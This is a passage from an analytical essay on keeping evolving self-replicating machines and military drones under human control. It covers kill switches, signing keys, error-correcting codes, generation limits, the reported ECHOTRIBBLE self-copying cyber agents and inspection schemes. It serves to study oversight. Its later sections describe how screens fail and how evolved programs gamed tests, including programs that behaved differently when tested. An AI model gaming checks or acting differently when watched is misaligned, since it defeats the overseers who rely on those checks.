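The drone factory belongs with EvoSphere. The factory's operators could move it up a row by making only exact copies of a version they trust. This would halt evolution but not the supply of drones. They would lose the adaptation they wanted, but they could switch variation back on later. A force whose units printed their own replacements near the front, with small changes, would be at the bottom right.

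The right-hand column is attractive because self-replicating machines multiply so fast. Ellery and Eiben give the formula

$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1+r)^i$$

where $r$ is the number of offspring each robot makes per generation and $m$ is the number of generations. For a machine they want to put on the Moon, they take $r=2$ and $m=13$ and arrive at about two million. The exact sum is 2,391,483, but it adds up the populations of all thirteen generations, so it counts a long-lived robot again in every generation it survives. The number alive at the end is smaller. Each robot makes two others and stays in service, so the population triples every generation. If it starts with one robot and none breaks down, the result is

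$$(1+r)^m=3^{13}=1{,}594{,}323$$

Two-thirds of those robots were built in the last generation. Operators who act one generation late therefore face three times as many robots. A factory that builds 1,000 drones a generation would have made 13,000 by the same point, and a delay of one generation would add only 1,000 more.

The tripling depends on every robot continuing to reproduce. If each robot made two copies and then stopped, thirteen generations would produce 16,383 robots in all, about 1% as many as with tripling. Limiting the number of copies per robot therefore greatly slows growth even where production is distributed, provided that the limit holds. A generation limit, which caps how many times a lineage can be copied, would restrict $m$ instead.

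### Scarce ingredients

Operators who cannot control every place where robots are built may still control something every robot needs. Ellery's lunar machine, which would copy itself from local rock and build infrastructure cheaply, is still a long way off. By 2019, work on its 3D-printed motors was nearly complete, but nobody on the project had printed the vacuum tubes intended as its electronics.

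The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so the machines would depend on salt shipped from Earth. Without it they could not make silicone plastics and oils or one type of magnet for their motors, among other things. They would also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which the operators would supply from a centre at the lunar south pole. These elements come from asteroid material at particular sites on the Moon, and without them the machines could not make tool steel or the cathodes of their vacuum tubes. Withholding either supply would stop the building of new machines, which gives Ellery and Eiben one kill switch on Earth and another on the Moon. They note that the salt switch would not work on Mars, and that central supply points become bottlenecks as the number of machines grows.

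An ingredient is good for this purpose if the robots cannot make it, find it or do without it. On the Moon, the geology prevents them from finding it. A battlefield, however, is full of wrecked machines and abandoned vehicles that could supply it, and Ellery and Eiben observe that an evolving population would waste materials unless it scavenged its failed robots efficiently. No public source describes a military version of their scheme, but it is possible to estimate roughly how well the likely ingredients would work.

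Chips are the closest match to the lunar metals, because a robot workshop near the front could not make them. But it might salvage them, since many drones use ordinary commercial parts and a wreck may contain a working processor. A better choice would be a chip that only one supplier makes and that the rest of the design cannot work without, though this would make the drone more expensive.

Batteries are also hard to make in the field and easy to salvage. Their advantage over salt is that they wear out, so cutting off the supply would eventually ground existing robots as well as prevent new ones, though this could take hundreds of charges.

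Withholding explosives would not stop drones from reproducing, because a drone can fly and be copied without a warhead. It would make unauthorised drones less dangerous, which may matter more to the people they could harm. The army would have to guard its ammunition from its own machines, and an unarmed drone could still ram something.

Signing keys look like the most promising way to control reproduction. A signing key is a secret number that its holder uses to mark a file as approved, and a chip can be made to refuse any program without a valid mark. Nobody can mine a key or salvage it from a wreck, as long as it stays at headquarters and the robots carry only what they need to check the mark. But if headquarters signs a design, any workshop can make a million copies that all pass the check. To limit the number of robots, headquarters would have to issue a separate signature for each one,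 tied to a serial number in its chip. The check would also have to sit in a part that does not evolve and that the workshops cannot replace. A thief who copies the key even once can approve robots until the operators replace it.

The enemy could also cut off any of these ingredients. If two authorities each control one ingredient, as in the lunar plan, either can halt production when the other fails to act. But the enemy then needs to disrupt only one of them.

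### What happens when control leaks

Suppose the factory builds its 1,000 approved drones each cycle, but workshops near the front print another five without permission. When one of these performs well, other workshops copy it. Each unauthorised drone lasts one cycle and leads to 0.8 copies on average. If $N_t$ is the expected number in cycle $t$, $a$ is the number of fresh leaks per cycle and $c$ is the average number of copies, then

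$$N_{t+1}=cN_t+a$$

Mathematicians call this a branching process with immigration, where "immigration" is the steady arrival of newcomers that no existing member produced. If $c$ is below 1, the expected number settles where copying and new leaks exactly replace the drones that drop out:

$$N=\frac{a}{1-c}=\frac{5}{1-0.8}=25$$

In a typical cycle, 20 of the 25 are copies of earlier unauthorised drones and five are new leaks. The operators have a permanent problem, but a small one. Their position gets much worse as $c$ approaches 1:

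| Copies per unauthorised drone | After 10 cycles | After 50 cycles | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 92 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 250 | 5 more every cycle |
| 1.1 | 80 | 5,820 | 10% more every cycle |

After ten cycles the four cases still look fairly similar, especially since chance could easily raise or lower the first figure by eight. An officer who counted 40 unauthorised drones could not tell from that number alone whether the problem was about to level off or grow out of control. Tracing where the drones came from would be more informative, because it would show how many were copies of copies.

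The total also depends on how the leak is related to authorised production. If the leak is 0.5% of the factory's output, because a fixed share of design files or parts goes astray, then expanding the factory to 10,000 drones a cycle raises the leak from five drones to 50, and the number of unauthorised drones eventually settles at 250. That total is still 2.5% of a cycle's output, but as the factory grows it could become large enough to do serious harm.

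These calculations treat $c$ as fixed, but evolution can change it, which is why Müller and colleagues distrust imperfect control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they conclude that centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be "absolute and complete". To apply their argument to the drone leak, suppose one in 1,000 of the unauthorised drones carries a change that raises its average number of copies from 0.8 to 1.1, perhaps because it is easier to print. With 25 drones in circulation, such a variant appears about once in 40 cycles. Its line usually dies out by bad luck, but it has about an 18% chance of lasting if the number of copies per drone follows a Poisson distribution. On average, a line that can grow without further leaks takes hold after about 230 cycles.

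That supports Müller and colleagues on the direction of the risk, though "absolute" is stronger than the arithmetic requires. In this example the operators have most of a year at one cycle a day, and every workshop they close gives them more time. Halving the number of fresh leaks halves the number of drones that could carry the dangerous variant. Reducing $c$ to 0.4 would cut the settled number from 25 to about eight, and any variant would then need a much larger increase in $c$ to sustain itself. The operators cannot stop monitoring the leak after one measurement shows that it is small. The rates are invented, and with a more common mutation the time could shrink from months to days.

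### One factory or many

Ellery and Eiben consider full centralisation the most aggressive of their safeguards, and impractical because it gives up much of the benefit of self-replication. That loss is serious on the Moon, where every machine shipped from Earth is expensive, but much less serious for an army with an industrial country behind it. Ukraine launches thousands of drones a day without any of them replicating. In war, the more important objection is that centralisation gives the enemy a single factory to attack.

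If an enemy has a 30% chance of destroying any given factory within a month, an army with one factory has a 30% chance of losing all production. Spreading production over four sites cuts that chance to 0.8% if the attacks are independent. But designs or parts can leak from every site. If each site has a 5% chance of an undetected leak per month, four sites raise the chance of at least one leak to about 19%. These figures are made up, and a real enemy might hit all four sites in one raid, but the conflict between surviving attack and keeping control would remain.

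An army might ease the conflict by letting workshops assemble drones anywhere while one well-protected office approved designs and issued a signature for each robot. Communications would then become the weak point, because a workshop that lost contact with the office would have to stop work just when the front needed drones most. To keep such workshops running, the office could give each one 100 signatures in advance. A workshop that was cut off, or that slipped out of the army's control, could then build at most 100 more drones, provided that the signatures worked and nobody stole the key. No one is known to have tried this arrangement, and commanders would press for more signatures in advance every time a workshop ran out.

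Central approval would also fit badly with rapid evolution, because the office would have to review every new variant as fast as variants appeared. If it approved whatever arrived, it would control how many drones were built but not what kind.

### ECHOTRIBBLE and software that copies itself

Closing a production centre would not stop control programs that evolve on the robots themselves. An armed force that wanted such robots would have to decide how their software may copy itself, and the US Army has begun to face a similar question in cyberwarfare.

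Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, revealed a US Army Cyber Command programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, using documents that the Army had circulated to potential contractors. The programme would produce AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own, to move through an adversary's computer systems and "neutralize" targets. That could mean disabling a target, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. The documents describe the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

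Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), which summarises Biddle's findings, describes a June 2026 presentation to vendors that showed the software arriving on a laptop, finding other devices on the same network and making copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Operators can set initial triggers that determine what the agents attack and where. The agents are supposed to destroy themselves after finishing their work, ideally before the victim notices. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes the Army's phrase "predefined triggers" for the conditions meant to help agents identify their targets.

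ECHOTRIBBLE is at an early stage, and no working tool is publicly known. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reports from public records that 65 companies' proposals were reduced to five and that the Army's technology centre and its non-profit partner chose one on 8 October, with a contract still to follow. Slides from June put delivery of a prototype at around 23 November, about six months after the start of work, which now looks optimistic. ECHOTRIBBLE is purely software, with no robot bodies, and the public accounts don't describe variants competing to leave more copies. The plan is for replication with changes to suit each device, not evolution.

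Its two safeguards, triggers and self-destruction, do less to control reproduction than they may appear to. Triggers restrict what an agent attacks but don't limit how many copies it makes. Self-destruction removes an agent only after it has finished, when it may already have copied itself. If each agent made three copies, as in the Army's example, and then deleted itself, the population would still triple every generation, as the lunar machines would, until it ran out of devices to infect. The Army could cap the copies or give every agent an expiry date, but the public accounts mention neither. Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including how it would prevent unintended damage.

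Secrecy makes reproduction harder to control. EvoSphere's operators can count their robots at the birth clinic, but ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are meant to send as little as possible back to the Army, according to Help Net Security. Operators might therefore learn of a faulty agent only from the damage it caused. If a copying error disabled one agent's self-destruct routine, that agent would stay on the network and keep making copies with the same fault after the others had deleted themselves on schedule.

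## Limiting heritable change

If ECHOTRIBBLE's agents could make only exact copies of themselves, no copying error could disable a self-destruct routine. Ellery and Eiben want that kind of protection for their lunar machines. They consider fully central production impractical, so they would let the machines replicate but guard the digital specification so well that it hardly ever changes. An army could likewise let workshops anywhere build robots that all match an approved design.

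Exact copying prevents new heritable differences but preserves the ones that already exist. The quirk that keeps some drones out of defended areas would therefore keep spreading unless the operators copied only one trusted version.

### How accurate the copies have to be

Suppose a specification is $L$ bits long and the copying process gets each bit wrong with probability $R$, independently of the others. The whole copy is perfect with probability $(1-R)^L$, which for small $R$ is very nearly

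$$F=e^{-RL}$$

Ellery and Eiben take this formula from research on digital organisms. For a specification of a billion bits (125 megabytes) and one error per billion bits, $RL=1$ and about 37% of copies are perfect. In a population of a million robots, about 630,000 would have at least one error. Ellery and Eiben describe this error rate as routinely achievable in space systems, but they also give one error per million bits as typical for spacecraft communications. At that rate, the average copy would contain a thousand errors.

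Most errors would do nothing or break the robot, but evolution needs only the rare one that helps a variant spread. The simplest remedy is to store three copies of the specification and take a majority vote on each bit. A bit then comes out wrong only if at least two of the three copies are wrong in the same place, which happens with probability

$$3R^2(1-R)+R^3\approx 3R^2=3\times10^{-18}$$

Over a billion bits, that gives each robot about a 3 in a billion chance of being a faulty copy. The expected number of faulty copies among a million robots is about 0.003, so the operators would have to build about 330 million to expect one.

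Each time a robot reproduces, it must take a majority vote among its three stored copies and write the result back into all three. Otherwise, errors accumulate in each copy. After 1,000 generations without repair, each copy would have about 1,000 errors, and about 3,000 of a million robots would have a fault that survived the vote. With repair at every generation, about three would.

Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies, modelled on the Space Shuttle's five computers. Three of the five would have to fail in the same place, which cuts the error rate per bit to about $10^{-26}$. Their target is much less strict, at $10^{-15}$ per bit for a population capped at a million machines. With a billion-bit specification, that target would allow about one faulty copy in the million.

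### Repairing an error with check bits

Three copies take three times the storage. An error-correcting code does nearly as well with less, by adding redundant bits that reveal where an error is. One of the simplest is the Hamming (7,4) code, which stores four bits of data in a block of seven. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even:

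| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The data 1011 becomes the block 0110011. Suppose a copying error flips the fifth bit, giving 0110111. Groups 1 and 4 now fail because each contains an odd number of ones, three, while group 2 passes with four. Adding the numbers of the failed groups gives the position of the error, 1 + 4 = 5. The decoder flips the fifth bit back and recovers 1011. This works for any single error because every position belongs to a different combination of groups.

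The repair fails when a block contains two errors. If the fifth and sixth bits both flip, groups 1 and 2 fail, the decoder wrongly changes the third bit, and the data comes out as 0101 with no warning. A decoder that rejected any block that failed a check, instead of repairing it, would catch both single and double errors. This works for a factory, which can fetch the file again, but a cut-off workshop may have no second source.

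At one error per billion bits, repairing blocks this way leaves about 0.005 faulty copies in a million robots. Majority voting gives a similar result but requires storing three billion bits instead of 1.75 billion.

In practice, errors often come in bursts, for example when part of a memory chip fails. Reed-Solomon codes handle bursts better because they treat several neighbouring bits as one symbol, so a short burst may count as a single error. Spacecraft apply one code on top of another, and Ellery and Eiben note that further layers can make the error rate as low as engineers like, but use more memory. Error-correcting codes have the best engineering record of all the ways to limit heritable change, but that record comes from communications and computing. Ellery and Eiben have no self-replicating machine in which to test them.

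### Generation limits

Ellery and Eiben would also cap how many times a lineage can be copied. Human cells have a comparable cap, the Hayflick limit, because the protective ends of their chromosomes shorten as the cells divide. Each robot could instead carry a counter set one lower than its parent's, and a robot whose counter was at zero could not reproduce.

In the drone factory, a limit of ten cycles would force the operators to start new lineages from a master file every ten cycles. The odds of disobedience would rise from 1/99 to only

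$$\frac{1.1^{10}}{99}\approx 0.026$$

so about 2.6% of the drones would be disobedient when the operators started over. A change with a larger advantage would get much further. One that quadruples its odds each cycle, as the unjammed radio band did, would go from 1% to a majority in four cycles. The limit therefore blocks slow drift and lets fast adaptation through, but it would also let through any kind of disobedience that spread fast enough. Starting over erases useful changes as well, unless the operators can recognise them and add them to the master file.

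The counter is also copied, so a copying error can break it. A lineage with a broken counter can continue after all the others have stopped, so selection would strongly favour the broken counter. Ellery and Eiben treat the counter as a safety-critical function that needs redundant copies. They acknowledge that the argument is circular, because error correction is supposed to keep the limit intact, while the limit is supposed to keep the population small enough for error correction to suffice.

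### Fixed neural-network weights

Error correction protects what a robot inherits but has no effect on what it learns afterwards. Ellery and Eiben would therefore also fix the weights of each machine's neural network, the connection strengths that determine how it behaves. Engineers would train the weights beforehand and build them into an electronic circuit that could not change them. The machines would receive messages but never send any to one another, so they could not pool their computing power. The researchers have built a two-neuron version of the circuit that steered a small desktop robot around obstacles, a much simpler task than a combat drone would have to perform.

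No two analogue circuits come out alike, so each one needs some adjustment after manufacture, and a circuit that can adjust its weights can learn. Ellery and Eiben admit they have not resolved this practical difficulty. An army could perhaps tune each robot's circuits at the factory and then lock them. That would work better for a fleet of standard machines than for one with evolving bodies, because every new body needs a newly trained controller.

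Fixing a robot's weights prevents them from changing only during that robot's lifetime. A drone cannot return with a learned habit for the factory to copy, but the factory could still give the next drone different weights. An army that wanted to prevent changes between generations would also have to protect the design file.

### Designs that break when they change

A different approach is to accept that errors will occur and make sure that no changed robot can reproduce. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments in Avida, a computer environment in which small programs copy themselves. The experiments indicate that a program can replicate but not evolve if every possible mutation stops it from replicating. Engineers might design robots with the same property. Most mutations in any design are harmful, but in these robots every mutation would end the lineage that carried it.

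Much of the thinking about such machines comes from nanotechnology. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build products molecule by molecule and could build copies of themselves. Many people feared that the assemblers would multiply and evolve out of control. Drexler answered that mechanical replicators are brittle compared with living things, and that building one able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal". Freitas and Merkle reached a similar conclusion in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a long survey of the field. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, so these conclusions have not been tested experimentally.

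Freitas and Merkle suggest describing a self-replicating machine with a blueprint of its finished parts, because this gives evolution less to work with than a list of steps for building it. The mathematician John von Neumann, who meant his theoretical self-replicating machine to be able to evolve, preferred the list of steps, which is much like a recipe. Changing an early step can reshape the whole machine, while changing a late one makes a small adjustment, so evolution can draw on both large and small variations. In a drone, an error in a blueprint might make one bracket too short to fit, whereas an error in a recipe could lengthen the whole frame and leave everything fitting together.

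However, brittleness is hard to prove. Freitas and Merkle quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asks whether anyone has audited a given replicator against all probable point mutations. A billion-bit specification has a billion possible single-bit changes. At 1,000 simulations a second, engineers could test them all in about 12 days, but testing every pair would take some 16 million years. A design that tolerates a few changes could also become less brittle over time. Ellery and Eiben cite work on digital organisms in which high mutation rates favoured programs that withstood mutations over programs that copied themselves faster.

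Encryption avoids most of this testing. Version 3.7 of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* (June 2000) recommends that any self-replicating device carrying its own plans encrypt them so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". The robot itself can then be as sturdy as its designers like, because only the stored file has to be fragile. The designers would need a cipher that spreads the damage from a single wrong bit through the whole decoded file. Some common ciphers would not work because they turn one wrong bit in the encrypted file into just one wrong bit in the decoded file.

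A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, can do the same job more simply. Freitas and Merkle describe it as an activation key. If the number does not match, construction stops, or the machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

### The nanotechnology guidelines and the broadcast architecture

The Foresight Institute developed its guidelines from a 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, whose participants included Drexler and Merkle. The guidelines discourage evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems, require replicated information to be free of errors, and restrict mutation to sealed laboratories as far as possible. They also say that replicating systems should leave audit trails, have termination dates and depend on "vitamins" not found in nature.

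The rules were voluntary. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, report that the nanotechnology company Zyvex was the first corporate supporter. Its president wanted funding agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge of adherence before they paid for advanced work. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and encryption, but the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

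The guidelines also recommend making machines dependent on broadcast instructions. Merkle developed this idea as the broadcast architecture, which Freitas and Merkle trace to a 1980 NASA study of a lunar factory and to Drexler's book *Nanosystems*. A central computer holds the plans and sends instructions one at a time to many simple constructors, which carry them out without storing them. Similarly, the nucleus of a living cell holds the DNA and sends out messages that up to ten million ribosomes follow to make proteins. Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because a constructor that loses contact with the computer can do nothing by itself.

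For an evolving force, the main benefit of broadcasting build instructions is that robots would have no specification to inherit. A transmission error might spoil one robot or one batch, but the next broadcast would start again from the clean master file, so errors could not build up over generations. Military workshops could print drones from instructions sent by headquarters. If the printers had no memory in which to record the broadcast, an enemy who captured a workshop would find no plans in it.

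The obvious weakness in war is jamming, which would halt construction wherever it cut the link. Freitas and Merkle note that local control is more robust and adaptable than central control. They accept the loss of robustness and adaptability for the sake of safety, but they were considering factories, which do not usually face enemy jamming.

Later work moved away from autonomous replicators altogether. In the sixth draft of the *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) cites a paper in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix argue that manufacturing does not need replicators. He recommends layers of protection, such as encrypted broadcasts to machines that store no instructions. He also concedes that "a sophisticated and determined adversary", which armies have to plan for, can get around most such controls.

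### What error correction cannot stop

An error-correcting code preserves whatever file it receives. If an intruder alters the drone's design and then calculates new check bits, every test passes and the code protects the altered version from damage. The code also preserves changes that a learning system makes to itself. If a drone learns in combat to give commands less weight, and the factory saves its program for the next batch, all three stored copies will contain the change, so comparing them won't reveal it.

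The figure of 0.003 faulty copies also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a bug in the copying program changes the same bit in all three copies one time in a million. A million robots would then include about one faulty copy, more than 300 times the calculated figure, and storing fifty copies would not help if the bug altered all of them. Using different programs and different hardware for each copy would reduce this risk but make every robot more expensive.

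Some faults arise outside the file. Freitas and Merkle quote Phoenix on what he calls "physical mutation", in which a badly built robot arm builds other arms with the same defect from an unchanged blueprint. Yudkowsky compares this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in the DNA. In the drone factory, a misaligned arm might mount every antenna slightly crooked, causing the whole batch to miss some orders. The defect would become heritable if that arm helped to build its own replacement. The operators would have to measure finished robots against the design to catch it, because no check on the file could reveal it.

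### Digital signatures and trust

Digital signatures prevent many deliberate changes. Anyone can calculate check bits, but approving a file takes the signing key, which headquarters guards. Headquarters signs a short fingerprint computed from the whole design file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint. A chip that checks signatures will therefore reject a design altered by an intruder without the key, and a drone cannot pass on what it has learned unless somebody signs the new version.

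A valid signature proves who approved a file, not that the file is safe. The operators therefore have to trust several groups of people:

- the officers who hold the key, because they can approve anything, including a version that obeys only them;
- the engineers who wrote the design and the software that prepared it for signing;
- the manufacturer of the chip that checks signatures, and anyone able to replace the chip or the checking key stored in it.

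Requiring signatures from two separate offices would make abuse harder, but it would also slow down every legitimate change. An old version's signature remains valid even after someone discovers a flaw in that version, so an intruder could reinstall it unless the chip rejected anything older than what it already had.

### Allowing change within limits

Feng and colleagues propose a middle course for their self-modifying robots, with three main controls. Trigger thresholds would let software change only for a reason, such as persistently poor performance. An adaptation budget would limit how much could change at once. The robot's fast control of its movements would stay separate from the slower process that changes its software or body.

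In a drone, the fast loop might correct for a gust of wind within milliseconds, and the corrections would not be kept after the flight. The slow loop might run once a day at base, where people would have time to inspect the proposed changes. Feng and colleagues propose logging every change and restoring an earlier version after a failure. In safety-critical uses, they would also require human authorisation before a robot could change its objectives, model structure or body.

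They write the limits on a single round of change as

$$C_S(\Delta S)+C_H(\Delta H)\le\beta,\qquad R(Z_{t+1})\le\epsilon$$

Here $C_S$ and $C_H$ are the costs of the software change $\Delta S$ and the hardware change $\Delta H$, and $\beta$ is the budget. In the other condition, $R$ now means the estimated risk of the robot's next state $Z_{t+1}$, not a copying error rate, and $\epsilon$ is the highest risk the operators will accept.

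A budget for each round does not limit the total. If a drone may increase the weight it gives to radar warnings by 1% a round, that weight doubles in 70 rounds without any round exceeding the limit. Freitas and Merkle describe a classification by a researcher named Luksha that helps here, because it measures how far each machine differs both from its immediate parent and from the original. With $d$ as the difference between two versions, $s_t$ as the version in generation $t$ and $D$ as the largest difference allowed, the two possible limits are

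$$d(s_t,s_{t-1})\le D \qquad\text{and}\qquad d(s_t,s_0)\le D$$

Only a limit that compares each version with the original stops gradual drift. It would still need a measure of difference that reflects behaviour, because a tiny change in a file can completely alter what a drone does.

Nobody has tested this scheme as a whole. Feng and colleagues list the three controls as directions for future research and give no values for $\beta$ or $\epsilon$. They also name goal drift as an unsolved problem for robots that choose their own tasks. Trigger thresholds are vulnerable in war because an enemy who can make a drone perform badly, for instance by jamming it, can also decide when it starts to change.

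Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone can fully control a system that still learns or evolves. They argue that "partial control is no control", and is even worse than none because it creates an illusion of safety. Their warning about false confidence is reasonable, particularly for untested budgets, but they go too far in dismissing partial control. A ten-cycle generation limit is only partial control, yet it keeps slow-spreading disobedience below 3%.

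### What a frozen force loses

A frozen force cannot adapt by itself, and adaptation was the reason for wanting an evolving one. In the earlier jamming example, copying the survivors spread an unjammed radio band from 50 drones to most of the fleet. By the time that change was nearly complete, the fleet had lost about 790 more drones than it would have without jamming.

A frozen fleet lacks the evolving fleet's 50 variants, so all 1,000 of its drones use the blocked band. Their return rate falls from 40% to 10%, and the fleet loses an extra 300 drones every cycle until engineers find the cause and issue a new version. The frozen fleet does better than the evolving one if this takes two cycles (600 extra losses), but worse if it takes three (900). This comparison leaves out any harmful variants the evolving fleet picks up and assumes that a variant with the right band already exists.

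An army could recover some of the lost adaptability by approving, say, twenty designs and letting the factory copy whichever came back most often. No new variants would appear, so engineers could test all twenty beforehand. The fleet could respond to jamming if one of the designs happened to use another band, but not to anything its designers had not provided for. A hidden tendency to avoid danger in one of the twenty would still spread.

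Freitas and Merkle expected evolvable hardware, left unchecked, to develop capabilities faster than centrally planned machinery, and they called this a temptation that conflicted with public safety. The temptation would be stronger in a war, where a force that has stopped its robots from evolving may face an enemy that has not.

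## Selecting for obedience and checking each generation

An army that lets its robots keep evolving can still try to control them in three ways. It can score the robots on obedience and copy those that score well. It can build restraints into their goals, which is called value loading. It can also inspect each new design and each new robot before release. Variants will keep appearing under all three methods, so the aim is to keep disobedient robots from leaving more descendants than obedient ones.

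### Rewarding obedience

The drone factory's trouble comes from its copying rule, which rewards drones for coming back. Ellery and Eiben ask whether a more prescriptive fitness function, the formula that scores each design, could control the direction of evolution. Their example is unpublished work from 2010 in which a program evolved the chassis of a planetary rover, varying features such as the number and width of the wheels. A model of how wheels grip soil calculated how hard each design could pull, so the formula replaced the environment in selecting designs. Ellery and Eiben leave open how to build such a formula into machines that copy themselves. The problem is easier for the drone factory because its operators do the copying and can apply any rule they like.

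Staff can refuse to copy a disobedient drone only if they recognise it, and they lack the information to do so. Under a stricter rule, they would copy only drones whose obedience somebody had confirmed, for instance from video of the strike. Suppose this is possible for 30% of the obedient drones that return. In an all-obedient fleet of 1,000, with 700 returning, that leaves 210 parents for the next batch, which is plenty. Disobedience then declines as long as staff wrongly confirm fewer than about 27% of the disobedient drones that return (30% divided by 1.1). But the rule favours anything that gets a drone confirmed, including a tendency to attack whatever is easiest to film. After enough cycles, the fleet might be excellent at hitting targets in open ground with good radio reception but poor at everything else.

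### Value loading

Eiben and colleagues take value loading from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their example is a robot that does not want to reproduce independently, so it has no reason to "revolt" against the central reproduction facility. In a drone, the equivalent might be a rule that a command from the operators takes priority over everything else, including a radar warning.

They advise against relying on this alone, because a robot's features change in an evolving population and its values are among those features. Suppose every drone starts with the rule intact, but the rule breaks in one copy in 1,000 and a drone with a broken rule has the usual 10% advantage. If $x_t$ is the odds of disobedience in cycle $t$, then approximately

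$$x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t+0.001$$

A fleet that starts with no disobedient drones reaches even odds after about 48 cycles, the same as a fleet that starts with 1% disobedient drones and no value loading. If the rule fails that often, starting with perfect obedience gains the operators almost nothing.

Checking the copies does help. If inspection removes half of the drones with a broken rule in every cycle, the odds settle where $x=0.5\,(1.1x+0.001)$, at about 0.0011, or one disobedient drone in the fleet of 1,000. Eiben and colleagues recommend a similar combination of unchangeable values, in robots that can otherwise change, and thorough screening of "newborn" robots before any leave the facility. They say both need new technology.

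### How much inspection has to catch

Inspectors can check the design file before the factory builds anything, and the finished drone afterwards. Checking the file takes little effort and would reveal an altered command rule, but somebody has to fly the drone to discover that a new wing drains the battery and sends the drone home early.

Eiben and colleagues also suggest using simulations to preview how the population is likely to evolve. They concede that predicting the evolution of real robots is not yet possible, and that there may be fundamental limits when many robots interact in a changing environment, but they point out that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being exact. For example, a forecast that return rates would rise because drones were avoiding danger would be useful even if the predicted date was wrong.

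If inspection removes a share $s$ of a disobedient variant in each generation, a variant with a 10% reproductive advantage dies out when

$$1.1\,(1-s)<1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s>\frac{0.10}{1.10}\approx 9.1\%$$

The greater the disobedient drones' survival advantage, the larger the share of them inspectors have to catch. If the enemy held its fire whenever a drone turned away, disobedient drones would return 100/70 times as often as obedient ones, and inspectors would have to catch 30% of them.

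The 9.1% applies to each kind of disobedience separately. Suppose the fleet contains ten drones that miss orders because their receivers are weak and ten that give radar warnings too much weight, and both kinds have the same 10% advantage. The factory tests each new drone by sending it radio commands on a bench. This catches half of the drones with weak receivers but only 5% of those that give radar warnings too much weight, because the factory has no radar.

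| | Weak receiver | Too sensitive to radar |
|---|---|---|
| Share caught per cycle | 50% | 5% |
| Growth per cycle relative to obedient drones | 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 |
| Expected number after 5 cycles | 0.5 | 12 |
| After about 104 cycles | none | half the fleet |

The test initially catches 27.5% of disobedient drones, averaged over both kinds. That is three times the rate the formula requires, but the test still fails. Inspectors reject about six disobedient drones in the first cycle and about one in the fifth because the kind they can detect has almost disappeared, and this drop in rejections makes the test look successful.

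A second test would help if it were independent of the first. Two tests that each caught a random 5% of the radar-shy drones would together catch 9.75%, just enough to make these drones decline. Repeating the same bench test would catch no more of them if they had passed because the bench had no radar.

False alarms also weaken the screen. Suppose the bench test wrongly rejects 5% of obedient drones. It now penalizes obedient and radar-shy drones equally, so the radar-shy ones regain their full 10% advantage. In the first batch, about 49 of the 55 rejected drones would be obedient, and a commander short of drones would soon question why the factory was scrapping them.

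Operators could measure the catch rate by secretly adding drones with known faults to the batch. With 400 planted drones, they could fairly reliably tell a catch rate of 5% from one of 9.1%. This works only for faults that somebody has thought of.

### Evolved programs that met the measure and missed the purpose

Researchers who evolve programs have often gotten what they measured instead of what they wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts, chosen from the work of more than 50 researchers. Several are directly relevant to the drone factory.

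Karl Sims, a pioneer of evolved virtual creatures, wanted bodies that could walk or crawl, and scored them by how fast they moved across the ground. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling from a height produced a good speed without legs.

Westley Weimer used evolution to repair software. One program was supposed to sort a list, and the tests checked whether anything in its output was out of order. The evolved version returned an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

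Robert Feldt evolved software to control the braking system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Solutions scored higher when they put less force on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They applied forces that nobody would have survived, but the values were too large for the simulator to store, so it recorded them as zero and gave a perfect score.

The case closest to inspecting newborn drones is an experiment by Charles Ofria in Avida, the environment of self-copying programs. He wanted to prevent the population from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then started to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs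 had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

Ofria changed the test so its inputs matched the normal environment's. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. He finally stopped the increase by measuring programs in the main population and removing any that replicated faster than their ancestors.

The test deleted the fast replicators it could detect, and the descendants of those it missed filled the space, though none of the programs was aware of being tested. In the same way, the bench test removed drones with weak receivers and left the radar-avoiding ones to multiply. For a military, the practical lessons are to make test flights as much like missions as possible and to keep measuring after release.

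The collection doesn't show how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and picked their favourites from 90 submissions, so experiments that went as planned were left out. In all four cases the researchers also noticed what had happened, usually because the result was absurd or implausibly good. It would be harder to notice a problem with a drone that turns for home with a plausible log than with a creature that falls over.

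### Choosing only which descendants run

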